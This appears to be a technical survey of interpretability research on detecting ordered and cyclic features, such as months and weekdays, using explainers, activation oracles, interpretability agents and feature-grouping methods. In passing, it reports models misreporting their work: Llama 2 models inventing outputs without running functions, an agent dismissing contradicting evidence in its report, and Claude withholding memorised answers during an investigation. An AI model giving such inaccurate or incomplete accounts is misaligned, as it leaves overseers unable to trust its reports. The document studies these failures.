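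It might still identify the peak. An experiment by Meng and colleagues could also be adapted to test for order. They reversed some directions and compared the descriptions. For example, "lessons learned" became "lesson plan". On an ideal circle of months, the reverse of January's direction is July's, so a verbalizer that has learned the calendar's geometry might describe a reversed January feature as "July". A real direction probably also has a part that all months share, and reversing that part could spoil the result.

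Activation oracles are more flexible because they answer questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a million examples, each pairing one or more vectors with a question about them. The questions are about instructions given to a chatbot, yes-or-no properties such as whether a review is positive, and the words before or after the point where the vector came from. In the main tests, the oracle has to reveal a secret word, a hidden instruction or the user's gender, or say what further training has changed in a model.

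Karvonen and colleagues also trained the oracle on feature directions, using about 180,000 yes-or-no questions written from existing explanations, such as "Is this feature related to sports?" and "Is this feature related to libraries?" This made the oracle better at describing features, but it did not surpass GPT-5 mini working from example texts, and they left the questions out of the final training set. All the examples they give are about categories. One could also ask "Does this feature respond more to January than to April?", but they do not report any such test.

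*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces eleven evaluations for oracles. The one closest to testing an ordered variable requires the oracle to identify the numbers in an arithmetic problem from the model's internal state. An oracle could do well on it and still be unable to report whether a feature's activation rises or falls as the number grows.

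Bauer and colleagues report that some oracles answer "no" to most yes-or-no questions, which would affect any test of order. On one task, this gave an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, although the probability of "yes" relative to "no" separated the two kinds of case quite well. A test that asks an oracle whether features are cyclic should therefore compare this relative probability across features instead of relying on the oracle's answers.

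The other problem is that an oracle can infer the surrounding text from the vector and answer from the text alone. If it recovers the word "January", it can add from general knowledge that December and February are the neighboring months. The answer would sound like a description of a response curve but contain no information about one. Bauer and colleagues reduce invented answers by sampling ten times and keeping only answers on which at least eight samples agree. This raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 47% to 94% but discarded four fifths of the cases. The method would not help here, because the oracle would use the same knowledge of the calendar in all ten samples.

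For now, explainers that read vectors are more useful before a sweep than after it, because they can suggest a variable to sweep. For example, an explainer might describe a feature as "position in a line" when the top-activating examples suggest only "newlines".

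## Agents that choose their own test inputs

Several research groups have given an agent the work of picking the variable, writing the test sentences and noticing when the result doesn't fit. An agent is a language model that can call tools and use the results to decide what to do next. Interpretability agents follow roughly the same loop, in which the agent writes a hypothesis about a feature, composes an input to test it, reads the resulting activation, and then keeps or revises the hypothesis.

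An agent that chooses its own test inputs isn't limited to a feature's top-activating examples. If those examples all mention January, the agent can still test July, but whether it does depends on its hypothesis. To test the hypothesis "month names", it could reasonably compare "The contract ends in January" with "The contract ends in Paris" to check whether months activate the feature and other words don't. Finding an order requires comparing one month with another, and the hypothesis "month names" gives the agent no reason to do that.

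### Functions with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) is the best test of whether agents can find a curve. It contains over 2,000 small functions that stand in for parts of a neural network. A thousand of them turn one number into another, and their response curves are known exactly. These include straight lines, square roots, steps and sine waves. Some have random noise, some behave differently within one interval, and some combine two simpler functions.

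The agent could run a function on any values from −128 to 128, several at a time. It then had to describe the function in words and write Python code that imitated it. If $f$ is the real function and $g$ is the agent's code, the normalised error is

$$\frac{\text{average of } (f(x)-g(x))^2}{\text{average of } f(x)^2}$$

and an answer passed if this was below 0.1. GPT-4 passed on 33% of the numeric functions, GPT-3.5 on 12% and the two Llama 2 models on 1% or fewer. The Llama models often made up the outputs without running the function at all.

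Complex functions were usually harder than simple ones. Schwettmann and colleagues chart the scores by subcategory without printing the numbers, so it is hard to tell how GPT-4 did on sine waves. There seem to be no published results for later models, so the 33% figure is a poor guide to what a current agent could do. The transcripts are still useful because they show where the loop can fail.

One function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around $x = 5.7$ and stays near 0.7 after that:

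$$f(x) = 5.2 - 4.5\tanh\big((2\pi/5.9)(x - 5.7)\big)$$

GPT-4 first tested the ends and the middle of the range, and got 9.7 at 0 and 0.7 at 128. After testing six more values, it narrowed the drop to between −50 and 50, then ran every whole number in that range. The outputs included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. Using coarse steps to find the change and then fine steps to show its shape is a good way to search. But GPT-4's final answer put the drop between −6 and 0, where the function is flat. Its code gave 0.7 at 0, although its first test had returned 9.7 there.

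An agent can thus plan a sweep well and still misread the result. A simple safeguard would have exposed this mistake immediately by running the agent's final code on the inputs it had already tested and returning any large disagreement to the agent.

The scoring rule would not have. If the test points are evenly spread, GPT-4's code has a normalised error of only about 0.04, because it is correct on the two long flat stretches. The rule can also pass an answer that misses a cycle completely. For a sine wave of height $a$ around an average level $b$, the answer "always $b$" has a normalised error of

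$$\frac{a^2/2}{b^2 + a^2/2}$$

which is below 0.1 whenever $a$ is less than about 0.47 times $b$, ignoring signs. The benchmark's appendix says that scales and offsets are random whole numbers between −30 and 30. If the two are independent and all values are equally likely, a constant would pass for nearly a quarter of the sine waves. Dividing by the variance of $f$ would fix this, since a constant could then never score better than 1.

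### The same model, asked for a concept

*FIND* also has functions that take a word and return a number between 0 and 1. The number is another language model's probability that the word is related to the function's hidden concept, such as road transport. For these functions, Schwettmann and colleagues scored a description by whether a judge could use it to pick the matching word out of three, so guessing would score 0.33.

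GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it had to find the concept by itself. It scored 0.89 when it was given ten words, two of them related to the concept, whether or not it could run further tests. Without supplied words, the models tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", and testing these reveals nothing about a concept as narrow as arachnids.

The results differ for a third group of functions, which apply a rule such as mapping a country to its capital city. GPT-4 scored 0.74 with supplied examples, 0.78 with its own experiments and 0.92 with both. A response curve is more like these rules than a concept is, because it has an output for every value. So an agent looking for curves should probably start with top-activating texts, which suggest the category, and then run experiments on members of that category.

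In the road transport transcript, GPT-4 described a graded response as if it were a category. It measured 0.98 for "car", 0.95 for "motorcycle", 0.54 for "scooter", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.13 for "train", but its description lists cars, buses, motorcycles and scooters together as words with high values. These numbers reflect another model's confidence, so they may not come from an ordered variable. Even so, the description omits that "scooter" gets about half the response of "car" and that "train" gets very little.

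In both cases, GPT-4 was told what sort of answer to look for. For numeric functions, it was prompted to describe what the function does, report any unusual interval, and provide code. For words, it was told that a higher value means a closer association and asked to name the concept. The numeric-function prompt could be used for the months almost unchanged.

### SAGE and the pull towards narrower categories

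SAGE, the system that refuted the "n't" label, works on real features. It uses GPT-5 for all four of its roles. An explainer reads ten top-activating texts and proposes four hypotheses, a designer writes test sentences, an analyzer reads the activations, and a reviewer decides what to do with each hypothesis. SAGE accepts a hypothesis if a test gives the predicted activation and rejects it if repeated tests fail. After a partial match, it rewrites the hypothesis. After a direct contradiction, it can keep the hypothesis and try a different sentence.

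Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 120 features from three models. Their main measure was generative accuracy, in which a language model writes new sentences from the description alone and a sentence succeeds if it activates the feature at more than half of the maximum in the original ten texts. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, Neuronpedia's descriptions scored 0.12 and SAGE's scored 0.67. SAGE scored higher in all twelve layers tested, by at least 0.11. The correlation between real activations and those predicted from the description improved less, by 0 to 0.18.

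These are large gains, but generative accuracy can't measure whether a description has the order right. In the version of the January feature that falls to zero in July, only the five months from November to March are above half the maximum. A writer given "month names" who picks months evenly would succeed 42% of the time. A writer given "January" would always succeed, and so could one given the full description of the yearly curve. The measure gives a higher score to the narrow label than to the broad one, but can't distinguish the narrow label from the curve.

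SAGE's loop has a similar bias. Under its review prompt, two or three tests per hypothesis are enough. If the designer tests "month names" with three random months, the chance that all three exceed half the maximum is only 7%, so SAGE would probably detect a problem. It would then rewrite the hypothesis, and the obvious rewrite is a smaller category, such as "winter months". Most of SAGE's published examples narrow the label like this. "Negative contractions" became "can't", and a label about land-based habitats and animals became the word "terrestrial" and pieces of it. Those changes were correct, but the same kind of change would replace a true description of the January feature with a false one, since March and November still activate it at three quarters of the maximum.

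One of SAGE's descriptions, for a Gemma-2-2b feature that responds to word pieces ending in "m", ranks them by strength: "UM" at least as strong as "OM", then "um", then "AM" and "IM". GPT-5 is prompted at the start to find patterns common to the examples, so the ranking goes beyond its instructions. This suggests that GPT-5 will report differences in strength if its tests happen to reveal them. For a feature that responds to months, a ranking from January down to July would be close to recognising a cycle.

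### InterpAgent's positives and controls

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a more systematic version of the loop, called InterpAgent. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures, then revises it to improve the weakest score. This can correct serious mistakes. One label described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but InterpAgent found that the texts that activated it were in informal French.

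In the main result, a revised description ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features across three language models, but this is not good evidence that revision usually helps. The agent made up to four revisions, so there could be four revised candidates and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's revisions ranked first for 79% of 300 features and Claude 4 Sonnet's for 83% of 60, both close to that figure. GPT-4o mini's ranked first for 64%, so the original came first far more often than one time in five. The agent could stop early, which would lower the 80% somewhat. Comparing the original with only the final revision would have been a fairer test.

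None of the seven measures compares one activating text with another. Two of them use the measured activations, a significance test and an effect size known as Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}^{+}$ is the average activation on the texts that should activate the feature, $\bar{a}^{-}$ is the average on the controls, and $s$ is the typical spread within the two groups. Variation among the activating texts increases $s$ and so lowers the score.

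For the same January feature, without noise and with controls that have zero activation, an agent that tests "month names" with one sentence per month gets an average of 0.5 and a $d$ of 1.9. If it tests "winter months" with four sentences each for December, January and February, $d$ is about 41. Noise would shrink this difference in a real feature, but the winter label would still score much better. The full description of the curve would score no better than "month names" if the agent tested it on all twelve months. An agent that tries to improve its weakest measure therefore has a reason to discard the months that show the shape of the curve.

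InterpAgent could also mistake a cyclic feature for a polysemantic one, meaning one that responds to unrelated things. It labels a feature polysemantic if two hypotheses differ in meaning and have similar support. This is useful for a feature that responds to both code and medical terms, but it could also split the January feature into "the start of the year" and "the end of the year", which is the mistake that the wrap-around test guards against. SAGE could do the same because it keeps several accepted explanations side by side.

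### Edited images and searches for a concept

Matched inputs are easier to produce in some settings than in others. Several of the researchers who made *FIND* also built MAIA, an agent that combines interpretability tools into Python programs, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). Marin-Llobet and Ferrando include MAIA among the agents that generate and edit images to find out what a neuron in a vision model responds to.

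An agent with an editing tool could make a sweep by changing one property of an image a little at a time, as researchers did by hand to study curve detectors. Sweeps are simpler in text, since replacing "January" with "February" needs no image generator. But the agent needs a reason to make the whole series instead of a single edit.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on how recent agents run experiments, although its task is the reverse of labeling. Ten agents received a concept and had to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. An agent could submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which features responded and how strongly. All 20 tasks concern categories, such as Portuguese, cats, tax filings and weather forecasts.

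One of the scores measures how well the chosen feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. If $p$ is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control does, counting ties as half, the score is $100 \times (2p - 1)$. Kimi K3 did best, with an average of 93, while features selected by experts averaged 99. A feature can get a nearly perfect score even if its activation varies steeply over the year. For example, a feature that peaks in January and falls to zero in July would score about 92 for the concept "month names", because eleven of the twelve months beat every control and July ties with them.

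The agents sometimes designed careful experiments. In one run, Claude Opus 5 examined a feature with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried two phrases that are not about cats, which are the kind of non-members a sweep needs. "Copycat killer" gave 44 and "Catalytic converter" gave 25, so the agent concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat".

In other runs, the agent designed a good experiment but drew the wrong conclusion. Claude Opus 5 compared matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but the feature it chose for Portuguese was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that had an activation of 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, which it dismissed as negligible in its report. GPT-4 made the same sort of mistake with its drop between 5 and 7, and newer models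 still sometimes make it.

On average, the agents wrote between 33 and 115 different texts per investigation to find a category. Testing all twelve months in each of five sentences would take 60 texts, which would fit into a single request, so the number of measurements isn't the obstacle.

### What the agent may know already

An agent could also report a correct cycle without having found it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied this problem on circuits, groups of model components that together perform a task. They used six tasks whose circuits other researchers had already explained. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 investigated each component, making an average of 14 tool calls over four or five rounds. A simpler system used the same model but read a fixed set of experimental results once.

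The agent did about as well as the simpler system. If this also holds for features, someone who already knows which variable to test may gain little from an agent, and could instead give an ordinary explainer the results of a sweep over that variable. An agent is more likely to be worth the extra cost when the variable is unknown.

The scores may be similar partly because the model had memorized some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one of the circuits, it recited the published roles of individual components without running an experiment. It had not mentioned this knowledge during the investigation. For other tasks, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

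The cyclic structure of months and weekdays is even easier to guess. Papers have described their circles since 2024, and an agent, like an explainer that reads a sweep, can also guess the cycle from knowing the calendar.

Haklay and colleagues tested for guessing by replacing the tools' results with a mixture of real and shuffled ones:

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

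Accuracy on the best-known circuit fell substantially when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so both systems did use the experiments. Accuracy barely changed at lower values, which could mean that the model relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

At $\alpha = 1$, this is the same control as giving an explainer a shuffled sweep and would also work for an agent. A mixture at $\alpha = 0.5$ is less informative because half of the original wave remains in the data, and an agent might reasonably find it.

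Haklay and colleagues also found that published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Feature labels can also be wrong or incomplete. If the published label is "month names" and an agent correctly describes a yearly curve, a judge that checks for agreement with the label might well mark the agent down.

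### Hypotheses that predict a curve

These agents could look for order with fairly small changes, most importantly to their hypotheses. The hypothesis "month names" predicts only which words activate the feature. "Month names, with a peak in January and a smooth fall to zero in July" specifies a variable and a shape, so it predicts an activation for every month. SAGE already requires at least one hypothesis about what will not activate the feature, and it could just as easily require one about how the activation varies within the category.

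The next change is to give the agent a sweep tool, because an agent that writes one sentence at a time is likely to change the wording along with the value being tested, such as the month. The agent would supply a few sentence templates, a list of values and the position at which to read the activation. The tool would return the activation's average and spread for each value, from two starting points if the variable might be cyclic. It should test every whole number by default, because larger steps can create false periods.

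The agent also has to choose tests on which its hypotheses disagree. Suppose it has seen that January gives the maximum activation, which we can call 1, and is considering four explanations:

| Hypothesis | January | March | July | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all month names | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Winter months only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steady fall from January to December | 1 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0 |
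| Yearly wave with its peak in January | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.93 |

Sentences that only confirm the January peak fit all four explanations, so even a dozen of them would not help an agent choose between them. Three sentences about other months can distinguish the wave from the alternatives. A July sentence separates it from the equal response, a March sentence from the winter category, and a December sentence from the steady fall.

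In general, if two hypotheses predict activations $h_1(v)$ and $h_2(v)$ for a value $v$, the most useful value to test is the one that maximises

$$\frac{|h_1(v) - h_2(v)|}{s(v)}$$

where $s(v)$ is the spread between templates at that value. With twelve months the agent may as well test them all. The formula is more useful for temperatures and other long scales, and for a second round in which the agent checks its conclusion on new sentences.

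When some months activate a feature only weakly, SAGE and InterpAgent tend to narrow the category. An agent should run the sweep first, because the weak months may fall between the strong months and the inactive ones in calendar order. If they do, the category was right, and the description should include how activation varies over the year. If the weak months are scattered, a narrower category or a different variable is a better explanation.

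No one has published a test of an agent with all these changes, but the pieces have worked separately. GPT-4 chose sensible values for an unknown numeric function, GPT-5 ranked word endings by strength, and Claude Opus 5 wrote good counterexamples. The errors in *FIND* and *SAEScientist-Bench* suggest that interpretation will be the weakest step, so the agent should have to compare its predicted activations with the measured ones before it finishes.

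### Cost per feature

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested their loop, InterpAgent, with GPT-4o mini on 26 features. For each feature, it made 13 calls to the language model, used about 17,000 tokens, took three minutes and cost $0.006. A label from a single call took seven seconds and cost $0.0002. SAGE used more tokens, about 26,500 in every round of a test with ten initial hypotheses.

They estimate $0.12 per feature for GPT-5.4, a more capable model. That is probably too low, since the same table lists GPT-4o mini at $0.002, a third of the measured cost. Scaling up by the same factor gives about $0.40, so a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost over $50,000. That is a lot to spend when most of the features are unrelated to any ordered variable.

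The sweeps are much cheaper because the autoencoder computes the activation of every feature in a layer each time the model reads a sentence, so the features don't need separate runs. A researcher can therefore run the 192 month sentences Dalili and Mahdavi wrote, calculate the shape statistics for the whole dictionary, and send only the promising features to an agent. Running the agent on the 77 month features they picked out in Mistral-7B would cost about $30.

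## Finding an order or cycle spread across several features

Suppose an autoencoder has seven features, each active on the name of one weekday. An explainer that examines them one at a time will label them "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and testing each feature on all seven names will confirm the labels. None of these labels could correctly mention a cycle, because the cycle depends on which features are neighbours. To find it, a researcher has to pick these seven out of tens of thousands of features, work out how they are arranged, and only then ask the explainer for a description.

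### Grouping by direction

Engels and colleagues grouped features by their decoder directions, using cosine similarity to measure how alike two directions are. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the directions for the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, the similarity would be 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

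The simpler of their two clustering methods links every pair of features whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Monday and Thursday can share a cluster even though they point in nearly opposite directions, because Tuesday and Wednesday connect them. On the ideal circle, any threshold between −0.22 and 0.62 links each day only to its two neighbours, so the links form a ring. A higher threshold leaves all seven features separate. Real weekday directions probably also share a component that raises all the similarities. Subtracting the group's average direction removes this shared component.

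The next step is to run many internal states through the autoencoder, set every feature outside the cluster to zero, and rebuild the states from the remaining features. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the axes along which the rebuilt states vary most, and the researcher plots them two at a time. The circle is easy to miss because the first axis usually reflects how strongly the cluster is active, and the circle appears on the second and third axes, which makes the whole shape closer to a cone.

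Inspecting plots of all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters would be tedious, so the researchers ranked the clusters with two statistics. One measures whether a two-dimensional projection of the cluster can be split into two independent quantities. The other measures whether most points fall in a narrow band, as they would if the cluster combined two things that never occur together. A ring fits neither description. The weekday cluster ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When the researchers combined the same statistics differently, weekdays ranked 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th, so someone checking only the top 50 could have missed them. Neither statistic depends on the order of the days, so a ring that ran Monday, Friday, Tuesday would score just as well, and a person still has to compare the order with the calendar.

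In Mistral 7B, moving the model's state around the plane found from the weekday cluster changed its answers to weekday sums. In layer 8, this worked almost as well as moving the state around a circle fitted to labelled days. In layer 6, it still worked, while moving the state around the fitted circle had almost no effect.

### Grouping by joint activity

Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. They argue that directions are a poor guide to which features belong together, because features that cover distant parts of a curve may point in different directions, and two features that jointly span a circle may be at right angles.

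Counting how often two features are active together isn't enough. A feature that is active on nearly every token coincides with everything, and two unrelated features can coincide because both tend to appear in, say, office emails. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. They record each feature $i$ as $s_i = 1$ if it is active on a token and $s_i = -1$ if it is not. The model gives each combination of active and inactive features the probability

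$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ is the direct connection between features $i$ and $j$ once the model has accounted for all the others. If the coupling is positive, the two features tend to be active together, and if it is negative, they tend to exclude each other. If it is zero, neither feature gives any information about the other beyond what the remaining features already give.

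With only two features, one can solve for the coupling:

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{p(\text{both})\;p(\text{neither})}{p(\text{first only})\;p(\text{second only})}$$

Suppose two features are each active on one token in 1,000. If they are independent, $J$ is 0. If half the tokens that activate one also activate the other, $J$ is about 1.9. If they are never active on the same token, the formula gives minus infinity, so the fitting procedure penalises large couplings to keep them finite.

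For the full dictionary, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the couplings by predicting whether each feature is active from the state of all the others.
2. Ignore the signs, so that features which exclude each other count as connected.
3. Divide the features into communities with strong connections inside them.
4. Keep a community only if a few dimensions account for most of the variation in its activations.

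The signs of the couplings matter again when looking for an order. If each of the seven day-of-week features is active only on its own day, all 21 pairs exclude each other about equally, so the couplings show that the features belong together but not which days are neighbours. If each feature is also weakly active on the days before and after, neighbouring days have positive couplings and distant days have negative ones, so the order of the week can be read from the couplings.

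Exclusion is also hard to detect when features are rare. In one of the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues used, an average of 64 of the 32,768 features are active at a time, so a typical feature is active on one token in 512. Two unrelated features with that frequency would coincide about four times in a million tokens. About 2% of such pairs would never coincide in that sample by chance, and the autoencoder has over 500 million pairs of features. Weekday features are probably rarer than average, so telling true exclusion from chance would require a great deal of ordinary text or a collection rich in dates.

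Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of how closely two features are related: the similarity of their decoder directions, the probability that one is active given that the other is, the correlation of their activations, pointwise mutual information (how much more often they are active together than expected by chance), and the Ising coupling. They took three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature and tested whether each measure separated the three sets. The Ising coupling and the conditional probability separated them most clearly, while decoder similarity and correlation failed.

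The test was very small, with only nine features, and may have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. The researchers' method for choosing a concept's top features removes what the first one explains before choosing the second, which favours features that point in different directions. The conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model and is much easier to compute. The test could only assess grouping, because three items have just one possible order around a ring.

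When applied to a whole dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. The most interesting group, which nobody had looked for, was for uncertainty in scientific writing and follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision. A group like this gives researchers a new variable to sweep.

Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the pattern of joint activity. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report trying similar methods on vision models "without great success". They also tested two ways of grouping features on artificial data with 128 known shapes. When the shapes occurred independently, the groups accounted for 60% and 65% of the variance in each shape's contribution. When some shapes tended to occur together,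 the first method fell to 41% and the second, which allows for the influence of other features as the Ising model does, fell to 59%.

### Testing a shape against known values

If the values are already known, one can skip the search and ask which shape fits them best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, do this for dates, durations and times of day. They give each internal state a label $y$, such as a date scaled from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. Each candidate shape then specifies how far apart two labels should be. With $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$, three of their seven candidates are

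$$d_{\text{line}} = \delta, \qquad d_{\text{semicircle}} = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi\delta}{2}\right), \qquad d_{\text{circle}} = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big)$$

The two ends of the year are 1 apart on the line, 2 apart on the semicircle and 0 apart on the circle, so choosing among these shapes partly tests whether the order wraps around. Another candidate, for unordered categories, puts every pair of different labels the same distance apart.

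For each shape, the method finds the linear projection $W$ of the internal states $x$ that best reproduces these distances. It then measures the error, called stress, on states it has not used for fitting:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

A circle fitted dates best in all eight models, if a circle with separate steps counts as a circle. When the question at the end of the prompt was about seasons, the same dates formed clusters instead. A sweep can therefore find different shapes for the same dates depending on the question in the prompt.

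The scores for different shapes are often close. For times of day, a circle scored best in seven models and a semicircle in the eighth. Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fits many times on different samples of the data before choosing the best shape. As a control, they gave the states random labels, which made the fit much worse. Fits to durations scored 2.2 to 2.6 with the real labels and about 0.5 with random ones (higher is better). The method only compares the shapes it is given, so it would not have found the group for scientific uncertainty.

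If weekdays are labelled from 0 for Monday to 1 for Sunday, the circle formula puts those two days at the same point, so the labels should go up in sevenths and end at 6/7. A more serious problem is that a linear projection from thousands of dimensions can usually place seven points anywhere, so it could fit a scrambled ring as well as one in calendar order. Testing on new sentences about the same seven days would not reveal this, because their states would land close to the positions already fitted.

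One solution is to fit the data for six days of the week and predict the position of the seventh, similar to what Štefánik and colleagues did with their decoders. Another is to start from the plane of a cluster found without labels. A linear projection of that plane onto another keeps the same days next to each other, even if it rotates, stretches or flips the ring.

### Dictionaries with subspaces as units

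Grouping would be unnecessary if the dictionary kept the circle together in the first place. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduce block-sparse featurizers, which resemble sparse autoencoders but have small blocks of directions as their units. Each block produces several coordinates $z$ instead of one activation. In two of the three versions, the featurizer keeps the few blocks with the greatest length

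$$\lVert z\rVert = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots}$$

and sets the rest to zero. The coordinates can be negative, so a block can hold a whole circle. In an ideal weekday block, the length would show that the text mentions a weekday, and the angle would show which one.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that on artificial data with known shapes, the best-matching block accounted for 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. They then returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and found that these neurons all draw on a single block containing the full range of orientations. The block also has components that repeat two or more times per rotation. One that repeats every 180 degrees explains why some curve neurons respond to curves facing opposite ways. If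 each neuron had been labeled separately, this would have looked like an oddity of a few neurons.

Blocks can still break up a shape. On Jerpelea and Ananthram's harder artificial data, a block recovered 77% of the variance on average, and some shapes were split between two nearly perpendicular blocks. If a ring were split this way, each block could hold only one of its two axes, and days on opposite sides of the week would look the same along that axis. Jerpelea and Ananthram's revised rule for choosing blocks raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

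Those experiments involved artificial data and vision models. For language models, Dalili and Mahdavi built a similar dictionary called SASA, and one of its groups in Mistral-7B represents the twelve months as a ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, they tested whether one group's coordinates could identify which member of a family, such as the days of the week, a text mentioned. Accuracy was 86.2% over ten families, compared with 68.9% for the best standard autoencoder using up to six features.

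SASA's groups nevertheless scored slightly lower on automated descriptions, at 83.2% against 86.3% to 88.4% for standard autoencoders. For this test, Dalili and Mahdavi reduced each group to the length of its contribution. On a perfect ring around zero, that length is the same for every day, so "weekday names" describes it completely. The explainer never received the angle, which contains the order. A group can also be too broad to form a single ring. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, and a researcher would have to separate these before looking for a cycle.

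### What to give the explainer

An explainer needs the label of each member, how much the members' responses overlap, and where the values lie in the plane. Overlap here means the cosine similarity between two features' response curves over the seven days. On the ideal circle, the numbers are as follows:

| Days apart | Similarity of directions | Overlap if each feature is active on one day | Overlap if each is also active on the days either side |
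|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The third column contains no order. For narrow features like these, the overlap should be computed from the encoder's values before ReLU removes the negative ones. On the ideal circle, these values give the same similarities as the directions.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to plot the positions for a group of features, and got the most faithful shape by projecting the model's internal states onto the space that the group's decoder directions span. Rebuilding the states from the group's activations, or using the activations themselves as coordinates, worked less well. The explainer can then receive each day's average position as an angle and a distance from the centre, along with how much the position varies between sentences. Stating which axes the plane uses and how much of the group's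 variation lies in it also helps, since a ring in a plane with 3% of the variation may not matter much.

The prompt should offer a line, a ring and "no order" as possible answers. A good description would be "seven features, one for each weekday, arranged in a ring in calendar order". Seven average positions can't show whether the group also represents time continuously through the week. Engels and colleagues found evidence that it does, but Gupta and colleagues found evidence against this.

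### Existing work on group labels

Researchers have asked language models to label groups of features, but not to report an order. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) includes a prompt that supplies each feature's activating texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model must caption each feature in one sentence, then group features with similar meanings. It could well group the seven weekday features, but the input includes no overlaps or positions, so the model could order them only from general knowledge.

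The best evidence that grouping helps is in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model to play the board game Diplomacy and used autoencoder features from another model to find out how its behaviour changed. A language model rated how interesting each feature was, and they left out those rated below 3 out of 5. The language model that did the rating then grouped the remaining features that had similar explanations.

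To test a hypothesis drawn from these features, the researchers gave other language models one passage from early in training and one from late in training, and asked which came first. A hypothesis counted as significant if giving it to the models made their answers significantly more accurate. Of the hypotheses from groups of features, 26 of 29 (90%) were significant, compared with 9 of 20 (45%) from single features.

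The successful hypotheses were about topics and behaviour, such as adopting the persona of Napoleon or switching languages mid-conversation. None required the features in a group to have an order. Some of the improvement may also have come from removing uninteresting features before grouping. The study is a good reason to describe features in groups, but it doesn't show that an explainer can distinguish a cycle of features from a list.

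### How surprising a calendar ring is

Seven features have the same 360 possible ring orders as the seven days in a single response curve. They have 2,520 line orders, because a line's starting point matters and only its direction doesn't. In general, $n$ items have $(n-1)!/2$ ring orders and $n!/2$ line orders:

| Items | Ring orders | Line orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 |
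| 7 | 360 | 2,520 |
| 12 | about 20 million | about 240 million |

The probability of getting a correct weekday ring by chance is 1 in 360 only if the researcher looks once. It rises to 8 in 360, or about 2%, if a ring with one pair of neighbours swapped also counts as correct. Searching several planes also raises it. Engels and colleagues examined up to four planes per cluster, and GPT-2 has 12 layers. If someone checked four planes in every layer and each gave an independent random order, at least one would match the calendar exactly about 12% of the time.

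A weekday ring is modest evidence by itself. It is more convincing if it reappears in new sentences in a plane chosen beforehand, or if moving the model's state around the ring changes the model's answers. A ring of all twelve months is strong evidence against chance even without these checks. If a dictionary has clear features for only four of the days, only three rings are possible, so finding the correct one is very weak evidence.

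These probabilities apply when the explainer infers the order from the data. As with a sweep, an explainer that sees the names of the days can write "arranged in a weekly cycle" without looking at the overlaps.

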